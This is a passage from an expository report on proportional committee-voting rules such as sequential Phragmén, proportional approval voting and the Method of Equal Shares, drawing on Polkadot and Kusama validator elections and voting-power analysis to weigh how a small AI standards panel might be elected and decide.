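A losing candidate has a claim under JR if voters with at least a quota of stake approve that candidate and none of the winners. The plain count left such candidates in every election. The 28 claims may come from far fewer than 28 separate groups of voters. One voter with a quota of stake and no winner on their ballot could give a claim to all 16 candidates they approved, so two such voters could produce all 28.

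Sequential Phragmén satisfied both JR and EJR+ in all 496 elections. The EJR+ result is more informative, because the rule guarantees JR but not EJR+. EJR+ was also harder to meet here than in many simulations, because the best-supported losing candidate under sequential Phragmén was backed by 3.9% of the stake on average, or almost 12 quotas.

The study checked whether the ballots were easy to satisfy, as they might have been if voters had divided neatly into parties. For pairs of voters whose ballots overlapped, it divided the number of shared names by the combined length of the two ballots. Two identical ballots score 0.5. The average was about 0.1, so most overlapping ballots were far from identical.

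Three other proportional rules also met EJR+ every time, although one of them does not even guarantee JR. The choice among these rules seems to matter much less on real ballots than in theorists' constructed examples. Sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares, which guarantees EJR+, agreed on 295 of the 300 seats on average and never differed on more than 11. Sequential Phragmén and the plain count agreed on about 263, so using a proportional rule changed roughly one seat in eight.

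Weighted by stake, Polkadot voters approved about 5% fewer winners under sequential Phragmén than under the plain count, compared with 24% fewer in the 100-ballot election. The gap is probably smaller on Polkadot because no single bloc there could take every seat under the plain count.

Most ballots stay the same from one day to the next, so the 496 elections are not independent tests. The voters did change a lot between the first and last elections. Of the entries on those two voter lists, 76% belonged to voters who appeared on only one. Results also changed more from day to day than one might expect from the ballots. Under every rule, an average of 13 to 15 of the 300 winners lost their seats at the next election.

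### The cost of taking over seats

Polkadot's designers worry about an attacker who buys DOT, enters new candidates and votes for them. The study calculated how much new stake the attacker would need if nobody else changed their ballot. In the 100-ballot election, the equivalent is the number of new voters an outside group would need to win seats for its own candidates.

| Seats taken | New voters, plain count | New voters, sequential Phragmén |
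|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 19 |
| 2 | 56 | 41 |
| 3 | 56 | 76 |
| 4 | 56 | 111 |
| 5 | 56 | 276 |

Under the plain count, 56 newcomers can outvote the 55 developers and deployers for every seat at once. Under sequential Phragmén, the newcomers must pay for each seat separately, and they must do so before the supporters of the candidate they want to displace can pay for theirs. To take $\ell$ seats, they need at least $\ell/t$ voters, where $t$ is the time at which the first winner they displace would have won. For example, P1 wins the fourth seat at time 0.050, so taking the last two seats requires at least 2/0.050 = 40 voters, and a 41st avoids a tie.

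The Polkadot figures follow the same pattern. To win a single seat, an attacker needed stake equal to 1.1% of the existing stake under the plain count and only 0.27% under sequential Phragmén, but from the fourth seat onwards sequential Phragmén required more. Winning a third of the seats, at which point the network is no longer secure, required new stake equal to 40% of what the voters already had. That was roughly all the DOT held by people who did not take part in the elections, so the study describes such an attack as highly unlikely.

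An attacker who added 40% to the existing total would hold about 29% of the enlarged total and win 33% of the seats. Under the plain count, about 12% of the enlarged total would be enough to win that many seats. The 40% figure therefore mostly reflects the rule's proportionality.

A standards panel may be easier to capture than Polkadot, where an attacker has to buy the stake, because fake registrations for a panel election may cost almost nothing. Winning a first seat also takes little support, which is unavoidable to some extent because it lets a genuine minority win one.

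### The check on Kusama

Kusama is a sister network of Polkadot with similar elections but more seats (1,000) and longer ballots (up to 24 names). The study collected 1,520 Kusama elections, each with about 2,000 candidates and 10,000 voters. These larger elections took longer to compute, so the study tested only 20 of them, spread evenly over the period.

The plain count left an average of 36 losing candidates with a claim to a seat under justified representation (JR) and 76 under EJR+, while sequential Phragmén left none under either. Sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares elected the same candidates to about 985 of the 1,000 seats. Taking a third of the seats required new stake of 43% under sequential Phragmén, compared with 22% under the plain count.

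This makes it less likely that the findings depend on something unusual about Polkadot's ballots. But Kusama, like Polkadot, weights votes by money and has far more seats than a standards panel would, so its results don't show whether the findings would hold for such a panel.

### Large holders and small quotas

On average, the 31 largest voters in a Polkadot election had more stake than all the others combined. They therefore averaged at least 1.6% of the stake each, or nearly five quotas when there are 300 seats.

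A single large holder like this acts as a cohesive group. They can claim several seats without finding allies or agreeing on a candidate with anyone, and unlike the patient advocates who divided between P1 and P2, they can't split by accident. The Polkadot results are therefore good evidence that the rule treats cohesive groups fairly, but much weaker evidence about whether scattered people would manage to form one.

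Many large voters are companies that also enter their own candidates, so their votes help elect validators that earn them money. Some run as many as 100 candidates and openly label them as copies. A committee of 300 can therefore have far fewer than 300 independent members. On a standards panel, one vendor could similarly fill several seats with its own staff, and satisfying PJR would not prevent this.

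Voters also earn nothing from a candidate who loses, so they have a reason to approve likely winners. This alone would reduce the number of voters with nobody on the committee, though it isn't clear by how much. A patient advocate would have no such incentive and might approve only a candidate with little chance of winning. Validators also all do the same job, whereas members of a standards panel would be there partly because they disagree.

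The number of seats is probably the biggest difference between these elections and a stakeholder panel. A group needs a third of one percent of the vote to have a claim to one of 300 seats, but 20% to have a claim to one of five. The study also tested committees of 200 to 400 members and found the same general differences between the rules, but these are all much larger than a panel of five or even 20.

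Another weakness of the comparison with the plain count is that voters filled in their ballots for an election under sequential Phragmén. Under a plain count, the largest holders might have coordinated on a common slate, or small holders might have rallied behind fewer candidates. The blockchain EOS elects its operators by plain count, and the study notes a series of complaints about centralisation there that are arguably related to the rule. These complaints are suggestive, but other differences between the networks could also explain them.

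### Polkadot's elected council

Polkadot also used Phragmén's method to elect a governing council, which is closer to a standards panel than a set of validators is. According to Polkadot Wiki's *Phragmen*, voters could choose up to 16 candidates and weighted their vote by setting aside a sum of DOT. The developers' documentation, *Crate pallet_elections_phragmen*, describes an election module that uses the sequential rule and fills all the seats at once, when every member's term ends.

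The council was meant to represent token holders who did not follow governance closely. It could propose referendums, cancel dangerous proposals and approve spending. In a post announcing plans to dissolve it, Polkadot reported that many community members saw low participation as the system's weakest point. Others argued that a decentralised network should not have such a council, even a larger one. Many also noticed that small token holders had little representation. The Block's *Polkadot to scrap its 'Council' body in new governance system* reported that Polkadot's core team thought the system was too centralised.

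CoinDesk (2023) reported that the replacement, OpenGov, launched on Polkadot in June 2023. The plan had been to deploy it first on Kusama. Token holders now decide by referendum on matters that the council used to handle. They can delegate their votes to different delegates for different types of decision. A body of technical experts can speed up urgent proposals but cannot approve them.

No critic is reported to have complained that the rule divided the council's seats unfairly between groups of voters. A different rule would probably not have satisfied the critics, because even a perfectly proportional council gives small holders a small share of the seats if they have a small share of the stake, and no counting method makes people vote. The council's end is therefore weak evidence against sequential Phragmén, but stronger evidence that a proportionally elected body can lose support, particularly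 if its voters would rather vote on decisions directly. Direct voting is less suited to technical standards, although delegation by topic could help.

### Validator elections in 2026

It is unclear from public documentation whether Polkadot still uses sequential Phragmén to choose its validators. A December 2024 version of Kusama's guide said that both Kusama and Polkadot used the rule and that a successor was planned. By March 2025, the Polkadot Wiki called it "one of the methods". In May 2026, the election software library, *sp_npos_elections*, still included it alongside Phragmms, a related rule that rebalances voters' support after each seat.

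A switch to Phragmms would probably have changed little. In the 496 elections, the two rules agreed on 288 of 300 seats on average. They chose different committees in 252 elections, and in 209 of those Phragmms gave its least-supported winner more backing. The difference in backing was never more than 0.02% of the total stake.

The way Polkadot runs the count may matter more. Parity's *Polkadot staking miner* explains that the calculation is too heavy to run on the blockchain itself, so outside operators compute complete results and submit them. The network accepts the result with the best score, which depends first on how much stake supports the least-backed winner, then on the total stake and how evenly it is spread. The score does not check PJR directly, so the PJR guarantee depends on what the operators compute. A standards body's much smaller count wouldn't need this arrangement.

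In June 2026, a change to the eligibility rules stopped the elections for three days. *Staking Election Stall PostMortem* (2026) explains that token holders had voted to require validators to put up at least 10,000 DOT of their own. A second vote let anyone remove validators below that level from the list of candidates. Of the 600 sitting validators, 67 were removed, although voters had backed them with about 96.6 million DOT.

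Without these candidates, the weakest member of the best available committee had only 666,297 DOT of backing. The network required a fixed minimum of 789,555 DOT, so it rejected every result. The old validators stayed in office until token holders approved a lower minimum. The ledger kept working and users lost no funds, but the two operators who had submitted honest results lost their deposits (one has since been reimbursed).

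The post-mortem attributes the failure to rules that each looked reasonable alone but that nobody had tested together on realistic data. A standards panel could have the same problem if it combined a conflict-of-interest ban, a minimum number of experts and a minimum level of support. Before adopting the proposed rules, organisers could test them together by recounting ballots from an earlier election or, for a first election, by using plausible invented ballots.

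### Sweden

Sweden has used Phragmén's ideas for much longer, but for a narrower purpose. Brill and colleagues note that Swedish parliamentary elections have used variants of Phragmén's and Thiele's methods to distribute seats within parties. Phragmén sat on royal commissions on proportional election methods in 1902–1903 and 1912–1913.

Under the ranked-ballot version in Swedish law, which dates from 1921, each ballot supports only its highest-ranked candidate who has not yet won. If all of a party's voters use the same list, the party's candidates win in list order. The method makes a difference only when supporters of one party use different lists or rankings.

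A separate calculation determines how many seats each party gets, so the Swedish version only shares seats among people who already support the same party. This is easier than sharing them among developers, workers and patients. Sweden's use of the rule does at least suggest that a public authority can administer a rule of this kind for decades.

The method lost most of its importance when Sweden introduced personal votes nationally in 1998. Voters can now mark one candidate on their party's ballot, and candidates with enough of these marks take the party's seats first. The law still provides for Phragmén's method to fill any remaining seats.

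## What a seat is worth when the panel decides

PJR applies to the panel's membership and does not cover its decisions. In the 100-ballot election, sequential Phragmén seats D1, D2, D3, W1 and P1. If this panel decides by simple majority and the three D members always vote together, the votes of W1 and P1 never change a result, though both can still speak.

The guarantee contributes to this because, on a panel with an odd number of seats, the Droop version of PJR entitles a group with more than half the voters to more than half the seats, as long as its members agree on enough candidates. Enlarging the panel would not help. With 11 seats and enough candidates in each group, the split would be six, three and two.

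### Voting power

*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) describes a measure that Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. Suppose every voter tosses a coin to choose yes or no. A voter's power is the probability that switching their vote would change the result. Members who always vote alike count as one voter. Counting how often someone is on the winning side would be misleading, because a voter with no power still wins half the time by luck. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union, but under the main voting rule that vote could never affect the outcome.

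Under simple majority, the united bloc of three has a power of 1, and W1 and P1 have 0. If a decision needs four of the five votes instead, W1 is decisive when the bloc votes yes and P1 votes no. This happens a quarter of the time, so W1 has a power of 1/4, as does P1. The bloc is decisive unless both of the others vote no, so it has 3/4. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, divides each figure by their total of 5/4, giving the bloc 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each.

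Felsenthal and Machover warn against using the index to compare members under different rules. If the panel required unanimity, the index would rise from 1/5 to 1/3 for both W1 and P1, but only because the bloc would lose power, since neither W1 nor P1 would be decisive more often.

The D members may not always vote together, since hospitals and developers disagreed over model cards. The table gives W1's power, which is the same as P1's.

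| How the D members vote | Simple majority | Four of five | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| D1 and D2 together, D3 separately | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| All separately | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

A four-of-five rule helps W1 and P1 if the industry's members vote as a bloc, but weakens them if those members vote independently. Coin tosses are a poor description of how people vote, but they show how much influence the rule itself gives a member, apart from anyone's opinions.

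A single seat can greatly change how much power each group has. If W2 had won the fifth seat instead of D3, the groups would have two, two and one members. Under simple majority, any two groups could then outvote the third, so each would have a power of 1/2. P1 would go from no power to as much as the industry pair, without gaining a seat.

### The power to block

When a decision needs four votes, any two members can block it. The bloc can therefore block any decision on its own, while W1 and P1 have to act together to do so.

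The effect of a four-of-five rule therefore depends on what happens if the panel does nothing. If a standard already requires model cards, the D members need the support of W1 or P1 to drop them. If there is no such requirement, W1 and P1 need the support of two D members to add one, compared with one D member under simple majority. A new panel starts without a standard, so the rule would probably favour whoever wants fewer requirements.

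Organisers could change the text that the panel starts from. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggest that independent experts write an annual report and that a council of 40 states can change the wording only by a two-thirds vote. On a standards panel, technical staff could write a first draft that stands unless four members agree to amend it. The staff would have considerable power, and someone would have to choose them. The UN proposal also requires a two-thirds vote for final approval, so the council can still reject the whole report.

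### Consensus and separate majorities

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for wood and paper products, tries to decide by consensus. FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* defines consensus as "the absence of sustained opposition", which doesn't require unanimity. If members vote, a motion needs two-thirds support overall and a majority in each of the economic, social and environmental chambers. According to FSC UK's *Global Governance & Staff*, each chamber holds a third of the total vote.

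Two chambers cannot outvote the third, but just over a sixth of the total vote can stop any motion. The campaign group Earthsight, a critic of the FSC, gives examples from the 2022 assembly in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. One motion would have required companies advertising a particular FSC certificate to handle some certified wood. It received 69% of the vote overall but failed because 74% of the economic chamber opposed it. A motion on tracing wood through supply chains won 74% overall but failed because the economic chamber voted 54 to 46 against it. The social and environmental chambers also stopped a proposal, backed by 73% of industry members, that Earthsight says would have allowed the FSC to expel members for denigrating it.

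On the five-member panel, requiring separate majorities would give W1 and P1 a veto each, since each is the only member from their group. The D members would collectively have one too. These vetoes would protect strongly against a harmful standard but do little to help patients who want a new one.

Separate majorities also require somebody to assign members to groups, and some winners would be hard to assign. B, the nurse whom both the workers' representatives and the patient advocates approved, could reasonably belong to either group.

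Published dissents give a minority less power but don't cause deadlock. Morse and colleagues would let any state on the council add a footnote of dissent to the report. They also recommend that the experts include all credible positions, partly to show where there is uncertainty. If P1 lost a vote on missed sepsis cases, a written dissent could set out the stricter threshold and the evidence for it. Nobody would have to follow that threshold, but hospitals could adopt it and a later panel could reconsider it.

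### Choosing members for the decisions they will make

Researchers who study committee elections usually judge a panel by how many of its members each voter approves. Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, instead judges it by its decisions. In the simplest version of his model, each voter cares about one yes-or-no issue, knows every candidate's view on it, and approves exactly the candidates who agree with them.

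The best election rule depends on how the panel decides. If the panel decides by simple majority, the best panel is the one in which the largest number of voters approve of more than half the members. If one randomly chosen member decides each issue, the best panel consists of the candidates with the most approvals. If the panel must be unanimous to adopt anything, and voters only want to block proposals, the best panel gives as many voters as possible at least one member they approve of.

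Applied to the 100 ballots, the model gives the following numbers of satisfied voters. The figures for a random member are averages.

| How the panel decides | D1 to D5 (plain count) | D1, D2, D3, W1, P1 (sequential Phragmén) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 55 | 55 |
| One random member | 55 | 42 |
| Unanimity, voters want to block | 55 | 100 |
| Unanimity, voters want to adopt | 55 | 0 |

If the panel decides by simple majority, switching from the plain count to sequential Phragmén changes nothing, because the same 55 voters still get their way over the other 45. The proportional panel does best when members can veto proposals and worst when they all have to agree on something new.

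Skowron uses the random member to represent panels whose members decide individually, when nobody knows in advance who will handle which decision. If each member of a standards panel took charge of one chapter, P1 would control a fifth of the standard, in line with the patient advocates' share of the ballots. But the chapters might contradict one another, and fewer voters would be satisfied overall.

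Skowron also mentions storable votes, the economist Alessandra Casella's system for giving minorities more influence. Members can save votes from one issue and use them on another. With three proposals and one vote per member on each, the D members have nine votes in total, and W1 and P1 have six between them. If the D members put three votes on every proposal, W1 and P1 can win one by putting all six of theirs on it. They would still lose if the D members guessed which one and put seven votes there.

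In a richer version of the model, Skowron simulated panels of 51 elected from 500 candidates by 500 voters. Candidates and voters were spread evenly along a line, and voters were more likely to agree with candidates close to them. Three election rules produced almost the same total satisfaction with the panel's majority decisions, but a rule that gives as many voters as possible a good representative treated voters at the ends of the line more fairly. Voters were also more satisfied with majority decisions than with decisions by a randomly chosen panel member.

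Jaworski and Skowron (2022), in *Phragmén Rules for Degressive and Regressive Proportionality*, used a similar model to test sequential Phragmén, which was not among those rules. Panels of 25 decided 100 issues on behalf of 200 voters. When voters clustered around one position away from the extremes, those who approved of more panel members tended to like more of the decisions. This relationship disappeared in polarised electorates. When most voters were at the two ends of the line, the few in the middle had fewer representatives but were happier with the decisions.

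Jaworski and Skowron also tested a version that favours small groups by making voters earn more slowly after each member they help to elect. If the rate halves each time, the 100-ballot election produces D1, W1, P1, D2 and W2, the same panel as with the cap on members with conflicts of interest. The developers and deployers lose their majority, although they cast 55% of the ballots. In the simulations, the adjustment barely changed average satisfaction in three of the four electorates. In the fourth, where most voters were near one end of the line, voters agreed with 56% of decisions on average, compared with 66% under sequential Phragmén.

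Another way to judge a panel is to compare its decisions with what the voters would have chosen in a referendum on each issue. *Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2020) does this for randomly chosen committees that decide by majority, counting how often voters disagree with the decisions. With three members, the expected number of disagreements is at most about 32% higher than with referendums, and the same calculation for five members gives about 22%. The excess shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the committee's size. These results assume that members vote for what they personally want and that every disagreement matters equally.

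By this measure, the panel elected by sequential Phragmén is perfect when the industry is united. The 55 voters would win every referendum, and their side wins every panel vote. Meir and colleagues say that representing minorities is not one of their goals. Their result is reassuring if a panel is meant to be a cheaper substitute for referendums, but it offers little to the 45 voters who lose each time.

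Majority votes on separate issues can leave most voters dissatisfied with the overall result. This is Anscombe's paradox, which *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) illustrates with five voters and three issues. Suppose two members of a five-person panel want local testing, disclosure and patient notification, while the other three members each want only one of these, and each a different one. All three requirements pass by three votes to two, yet three of the five members oppose two of the three requirements. A final vote on the whole text would let them reject it, and might encourage members to bargain earlier.

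### Delegates and trustees

So far, we have assumed that members vote as their supporters would want. Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who follows voters' instructions, from a trustee, who uses their own judgement about what is good for the voters. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin found neither position adequate alone. She argued that representatives should act independently but should not keep going against their voters' wishes without a good explanation.

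Suppose the patient advocates want hospitals to ask for consent before using a sepsis alert, and P1 then sees evidence that asking would delay treatment. As a delegate, P1 would still vote for consent, but as a trustee, P1 could vote against it and explain why. The case for a panel rests largely on its members' expertise, which favours trustees. But the more freedom members have, the harder it is to predict their votes from the approval ballots.

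It is also unclear whose instructions a delegate would follow. With a secret ballot, members don't know who approved them. Even if they did, a candidate like B has supporters in two groups, and when those groups disagree, a delegate who counts supporters will side with the workers' representatives, who outnumber the patient advocates. Revel and colleagues distinguish selection methods that link every voter to a member they support from methods that leave some voters with a representative they did not choose. They leave accountability out of their framework, and linking a voter to a member does not make the member answer to anyone.

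Re-election gives some groups control over panel members. If the 20 patient advocates are unhappy with P1 and all approve only P2 next time, P2 is certain to win. They have less control over B, whom the workers' representatives might re-elect without them. They also lose their control over P1 if P1 is not standing again.

Letting voters dismiss members during their term is riskier. If the whole electorate decided by majority, the 55 developers and deployers could remove P1 for doing what the patient advocates wanted. Restricting the vote to P1's supporters would require a record of who they were, which a secret ballot is meant to prevent. Publishing every member's votes, with reasons, would be simpler and let voters judge members at the next election. But it would also let employers and funders see how members voted, which could discourage a D member from voting against the industry.

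### Influence on the draft

P1 may change a standard without casting a decisive vote. A patient advocate might point out that an alert works badly for people who cannot describe their symptoms, and developers who had overlooked this might willingly add a test. This is most likely to work when members share a goal but lack information. If the D members already know about the problem and object to the cost of fixing it, hearing about it again probably won't change their votes.

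Simulations in *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections* (2023) give some support for this. Even one round of discussion improved the results under every voting rule tested, partly because members of the minority could influence the majority. Further rounds brought more consensus, but the paper warns that this may come at the expense of minority opinions. The evidence is fairly weak for a standards panel, because the discussions take place among simulated voters before an election, and the model determines how readily they change their minds.

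Influence also depends on being involved early. The FSC usually debates each motion for about 15 minutes at its assembly, which leaves little time to rewrite it. Morse and colleagues propose that industry and civil society comment on working drafts at least three times a year, starting early in the process.

European work on AI standards shows how a deadline can narrow participation. In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC asked their AI committee to have a small group of already active experts finish six delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says wider working groups would still see the drafts and comment before a public enquiry. But if the enquiry vote was positive, the bodies could skip the formal vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several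 committee members warned the change could undermine consensus.

*AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that the bodies had also postponed until after the enquiry any new proposals not directly linked to the official AI standards request. Someone who wanted to raise a different problem would have had to wait, however good their argument was.

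A five-member panel is small enough for everyone to take part in drafting, but the D members could divide the chapters among themselves and get help from their employers' staff, while P1 would have to read everything alone. Independent technical staff serving all five members would help P1 more than extra speaking time. The panel could also require a written answer to any amendment it rejects, so that the majority would at least have to address the argument.

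## Voting rules with stronger guarantees

Some proportional rules for approval ballots guarantee more than sequential Phragmén does. Sequential Phragmén satisfies PJR+, under which a group can get its share of seats even if no single voter in it approves more than one panel member. EJR rules this out. Proportional approval voting and the Method of Equal Shares both satisfy EJR and its stricter version, EJR+. A rule from 2026 goes further and always elects a panel in the core.

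### Proportional approval voting

Proportional approval voting, which Thiele proposed in 1895, compares whole panels. A voter who approves $m$ members of a panel adds $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$ to its score, and the panel with the highest score wins. In the 100-ballot election, the score of D1, D2, D3, W1 and P1 is

$$55\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13\right) + 25 + 20 = 145.8$$

Replacing D3 with W2 lowers the score to 140.0, and the five D candidates together score 125.6. The winning panel is therefore the same as under sequential Phragmén.

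Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) give a short argument in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that the rule satisfies EJR+. Suppose $\ell$ quotas of voters all approve a losing candidate, and each approves fewer than $\ell$ panel members. Adding the candidate to the panel would raise the score by at least $1/\ell$ for each of these voters, or $n/k$ in total. Removing some member of the enlarged panel would then lower the score by at most $n/(k+1)$, because the reductions from removing each of the $k+1$ members separately sum to at most $n$. With 100 voters and five seats, the swap would gain at least 20 points and lose at most 16.7, so the original panel cannot have had the highest score. The same argument works for groups that only exceed the Droop quota.

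In the 12-seat election where sequential Phragmén failed EJR, each of the four voters who agreed on a and b approved only one member of the winning panel. Under proportional approval voting, three panels tie for first place in that election, and on each panel at least two of the four voters approve two members.

Proportional approval voting does not guarantee priceability, which can matter more than EJR on a panel of five. When the workers' representatives and patient advocates all approved B, sequential Phragmén elected D1, B, D2, D3 and W1. Proportional approval voting elects D4 instead of W1, because D4 adds 55/4 = 13.75 points and W1 adds only 25/2 = 12.5. The developers and deployers then hold four of the five seats, and the other 45 voters share one member. Proportional approval voting counts B as a whole representative for each of those 45 voters, although each would have paid only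 1/45 of a unit to elect B under sequential Phragmén.

Papasotiropoulos (2026) notes in *Reverse Sequential Proportional Approval Voting Rule* that finding the best panel is also NP-hard. This matters little for a panel of five, but there are more than $10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 members from 100 candidates. The Python code that accompanies *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* includes this rule, so an organiser would not have to program it. Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat (2025) report in *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation* that adding one approval can change every member of the committee. The same is true of sequential Phragmén, so this is no reason to prefer either rule.

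### The Method of Equal Shares

Peters and Skowron proposed a rule that uses money, like sequential Phragmén, but gives voters all of it at the start.

1. Each voter receives $k/n$ units, and each panel member costs one unit.
2. A candidate's supporters split the cost equally. Anyone who cannot afford an equal share pays whatever they have left, and the others cover the difference.
3. Among the candidates whose supporters can pay, the rule elects the one with the lowest maximum payment per voter.
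4. The count stops when no remaining candidate's supporters have one unit between them.

In the 100-ballot election, each voter starts with 0.05 of a unit. Each developer or deployer spends 0.018 on D1 and 0.018 on D2, each workers' representative spends 0.040 on W1, and each patient advocate spends 0.050 on P1. The developers and deployers now have 0.75 of a unit left between them, and the workers' representatives have 0.25. Neither group has the full unit needed to elect another candidate, so the fifth seat stays empty.

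Organisers therefore need a second procedure to fill the panel. One option is to let all voters earn more money at the same rate, as under sequential Phragmén. This gives the seat to D3 and keeps the panel priceable. Without this step, the developers and deployers would have only two members, although their 55 votes make up three Droop quotas. The simulation with the scattered group showed that the second procedure can matter a great deal.

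The 12-seat election shows what voters gain from having their money at the start. Each of the 24 voters has 0.5. Twenty of them spend it all on c3 to c12, each paying 0.05 per member. The other four have two units in total, so they can buy both a and b, each paying 0.25 per member. Under sequential Phragmén, these four had already spent too much on c1 and c2 to buy a and b.

The same reasoning proves EJR+. A group with $\ell$ quotas could buy a candidate they all approve for at most $k/(\ell n)$ each, which is $1/\ell$ of a voter's budget. As long as everyone in the group can pay that much, no voter pays more than that for any member. The first voter in the group who can no longer pay it has therefore already helped to buy at least $\ell$ members.

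### The core and blocking coalitions

EJR and EJR+ cover only groups whose members share approved candidates. The core also covers groups whose members like different candidates. A coalition $S$ blocks a panel $W$ if there is a set of candidates $T$ such that

$$|S| \ge |T|\,\frac{n}{k}$$

and every voter in $S$ approves more candidates in $T$ than in $W$. A panel is in the core if no coalition blocks it. The 20 patient advocates, for example, block the panel of five D candidates by proposing P1 alone. In the 12-seat election, the four voters who agree on a and b block the panel that sequential Phragmén elects, so that rule does not always satisfy the core.

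Becker and colleagues give an example, with four voters and eight seats, of a problem that EJR does not rule out. Voters 1 and 2 both approve the same two candidates, and each also approves one candidate that no one else does. Voters 3 and 4 both approve the same six other candidates. One of the panels with the highest score under proportional approval voting consists of the two candidates shared by voters 1 and 2 and all six approved by voters 3 and 4. But voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate, so they can claim four seats, enough for all four candidates they approve. Each would then have three approved members on the panel instead of two. Sequential Phragmén elects those four candidates and four of the other six.

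Proportional approval voting never has this problem on panels of at most seven seats. Peters proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (2025) that its winning panels of that size are always in the core. So even the panel of D1, D2, D3, D4 and B is in the core. The 45 other voters would all be better off with B, W1 and P1, but a group needs 60 voters to claim three seats.

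Peters and Skowron show that, on larger panels, the rule comes within a factor of two of the core in terms of satisfaction, meaning that no coalition can use its share of seats to at least double the number of members that every one of its voters approves of. *Selecting Matchings via Multiwinner Voting* (2021) shows that the Method of Equal Shares can also fail the core, using an election in which each candidate is a whole set of pairings between people.

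### The proof that the core is never empty

For years, nobody knew whether every election had a panel in the core. The 2017 paper that introduced the condition to approval voting described it as one that "appears to be too demanding", according to *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026). The later paper proved that a core panel exists when voters cast at most seven different ballots. In September 2026, Becker and colleagues proved that one exists in every election.

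Their proof uses a new system of payments, in which each voter has a budget of one unit and the most a member can cost is a whole quota of units. A panel is in the core if voters can divide their budgets in a way that meets four conditions:

- Each voter divides the whole budget between panel members they approve and an unspent reserve.
- The reserve is at least as large as the voter's payment to any one member.
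- The supporters of each losing candidate together hold less than one quota in reserve.
- No panel member receives more than one quota.

For the panel of D1, D2, D3, W1 and P1, an equal division works. The developers and deployers give a quarter of their budgets to each of their three members and keep a quarter, while everyone else gives half to their one member and keeps half. D4's supporters have 13.75 units left and W2's have 12.5, both below the quota of 20. No member receives more than 13.75 units.

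The conditions rule out a blocking coalition. Suppose a coalition prefers a set $T$. Let its voters keep their payments to current members in $T$ and pay their full reserve to each newcomer they approve. Each voter in the coalition gains more approved members than they lose, and the reserve is at least as large as any payment, so each pays at least one unit. But no candidate in $T$ can receive more than a quota, and each newcomer receives less than one. The coalition must therefore have fewer than $|T|$ quotas of voters, which is too few to claim those seats.

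Becker and colleagues find a suitable panel with what they call the harmonic entropy rule. It considers every panel together with every division of the budgets that meets all the conditions except the one on losing candidates. Each voter's division receives a score, and the rule chooses the panel with the highest possible total. A budget split into $d$ equal parts, including the reserve, scores $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{d-1}$, exactly as under proportional approval voting. For an uneven division $x$, the score is

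$$F(x) = F(x^+) - \max_j x_j$$

where $x^+$ is the division after adding one more part, with the money for it coming from the largest existing parts. Repeating this step eventually makes all the parts equal, so the formula always gives a number.

This changes the result in the election with B. If D1, D2, D3, D4 and B won, the 45 voters who approve B could pay at most 20 units, or 4/9 each, and would keep 5/9. Adding a third part gives three thirds, which score 1.5, so each of these voters scores 1.5 − 5/9 = 0.944 instead of 1. The panel's total falls from 159.6 to 157.1. The panel with W1 instead of D4 can use equal divisions without exceeding the cap, so its total stays at 158.3 and it wins. The harmonic entropy rule therefore agrees with sequential Phragmén here.

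The proof that the winning panel meets the remaining condition follows the earlier swap argument. If a losing candidate's supporters held a quota or more in reserve, adding that candidate would raise the total by at least a quota. Removing some member would then lower the total by at most $n/(k+1)$, which is less than a quota. The swap would therefore produce a panel with a higher total than the winning panel, which is a contradiction.

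Finding the panel with the highest total is NP-hard, but the argument works for any panel that no single swap would improve by much. A computer can find one by starting with any panel and repeatedly making swaps that raise the total by enough. This takes polynomial time and at most 137 swaps for five seats and about 3,000 for 20, however many people vote. But checking each possible swap requires solving a linear program. With 20 seats and 1,000 voters, these programs could have hundreds of millions of variables if the software followed the paper's construction literally. A practical version would probably have to group identical ballots or use other shortcuts.

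The theorem has also passed a formal check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof during a long interactive session. Becker and colleagues had asked for an approximate result, and the model first reached a factor of about 2.065. Further prompts to improve this factor led to the payment scores. The researchers suggested aiming for core+, their name for a condition slightly stronger than the core, and the four payment conditions are equivalent to it. They also checked and rewrote the proof and extended the results, partly with help from two other AI models.

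Core+ is easier to audit than the core, because anyone with the ballots and a table of payments can check its four conditions by addition. An organiser could elect a panel by sequential Phragmén and then test whether it satisfies core+. The panels in both five-seat examples satisfy it.

However, the harmonic entropy rule does not always produce a priceable panel. The rule in Teh (2026), *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, may be a better compromise. It runs in polynomial time and combines priceability with a Droop version of full justified representation (FJR), a condition between EJR and the core in strength. If a group is large enough to claim a set of candidates, and each of its voters approves at least $\beta$ of them, FJR requires some voter in the group to approve at least $\beta$ panel members.

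### How close sequential Phragmén comes to the core

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Sequential Phragmén Guarantees 2-Approximate Core Stability*, prove that sequential Phragmén is always within a factor of two of the core. The factor multiplies the number of voters a coalition needs for each seat it claims, as Becker and colleagues explain in their survey of earlier results. It does not change how much better off the coalition's members must be. In the notation of *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections* (2025), the number of voters who prefer any set $T$ to the elected panel is less than

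$$2\,|T|\,\frac{n}{k}$$

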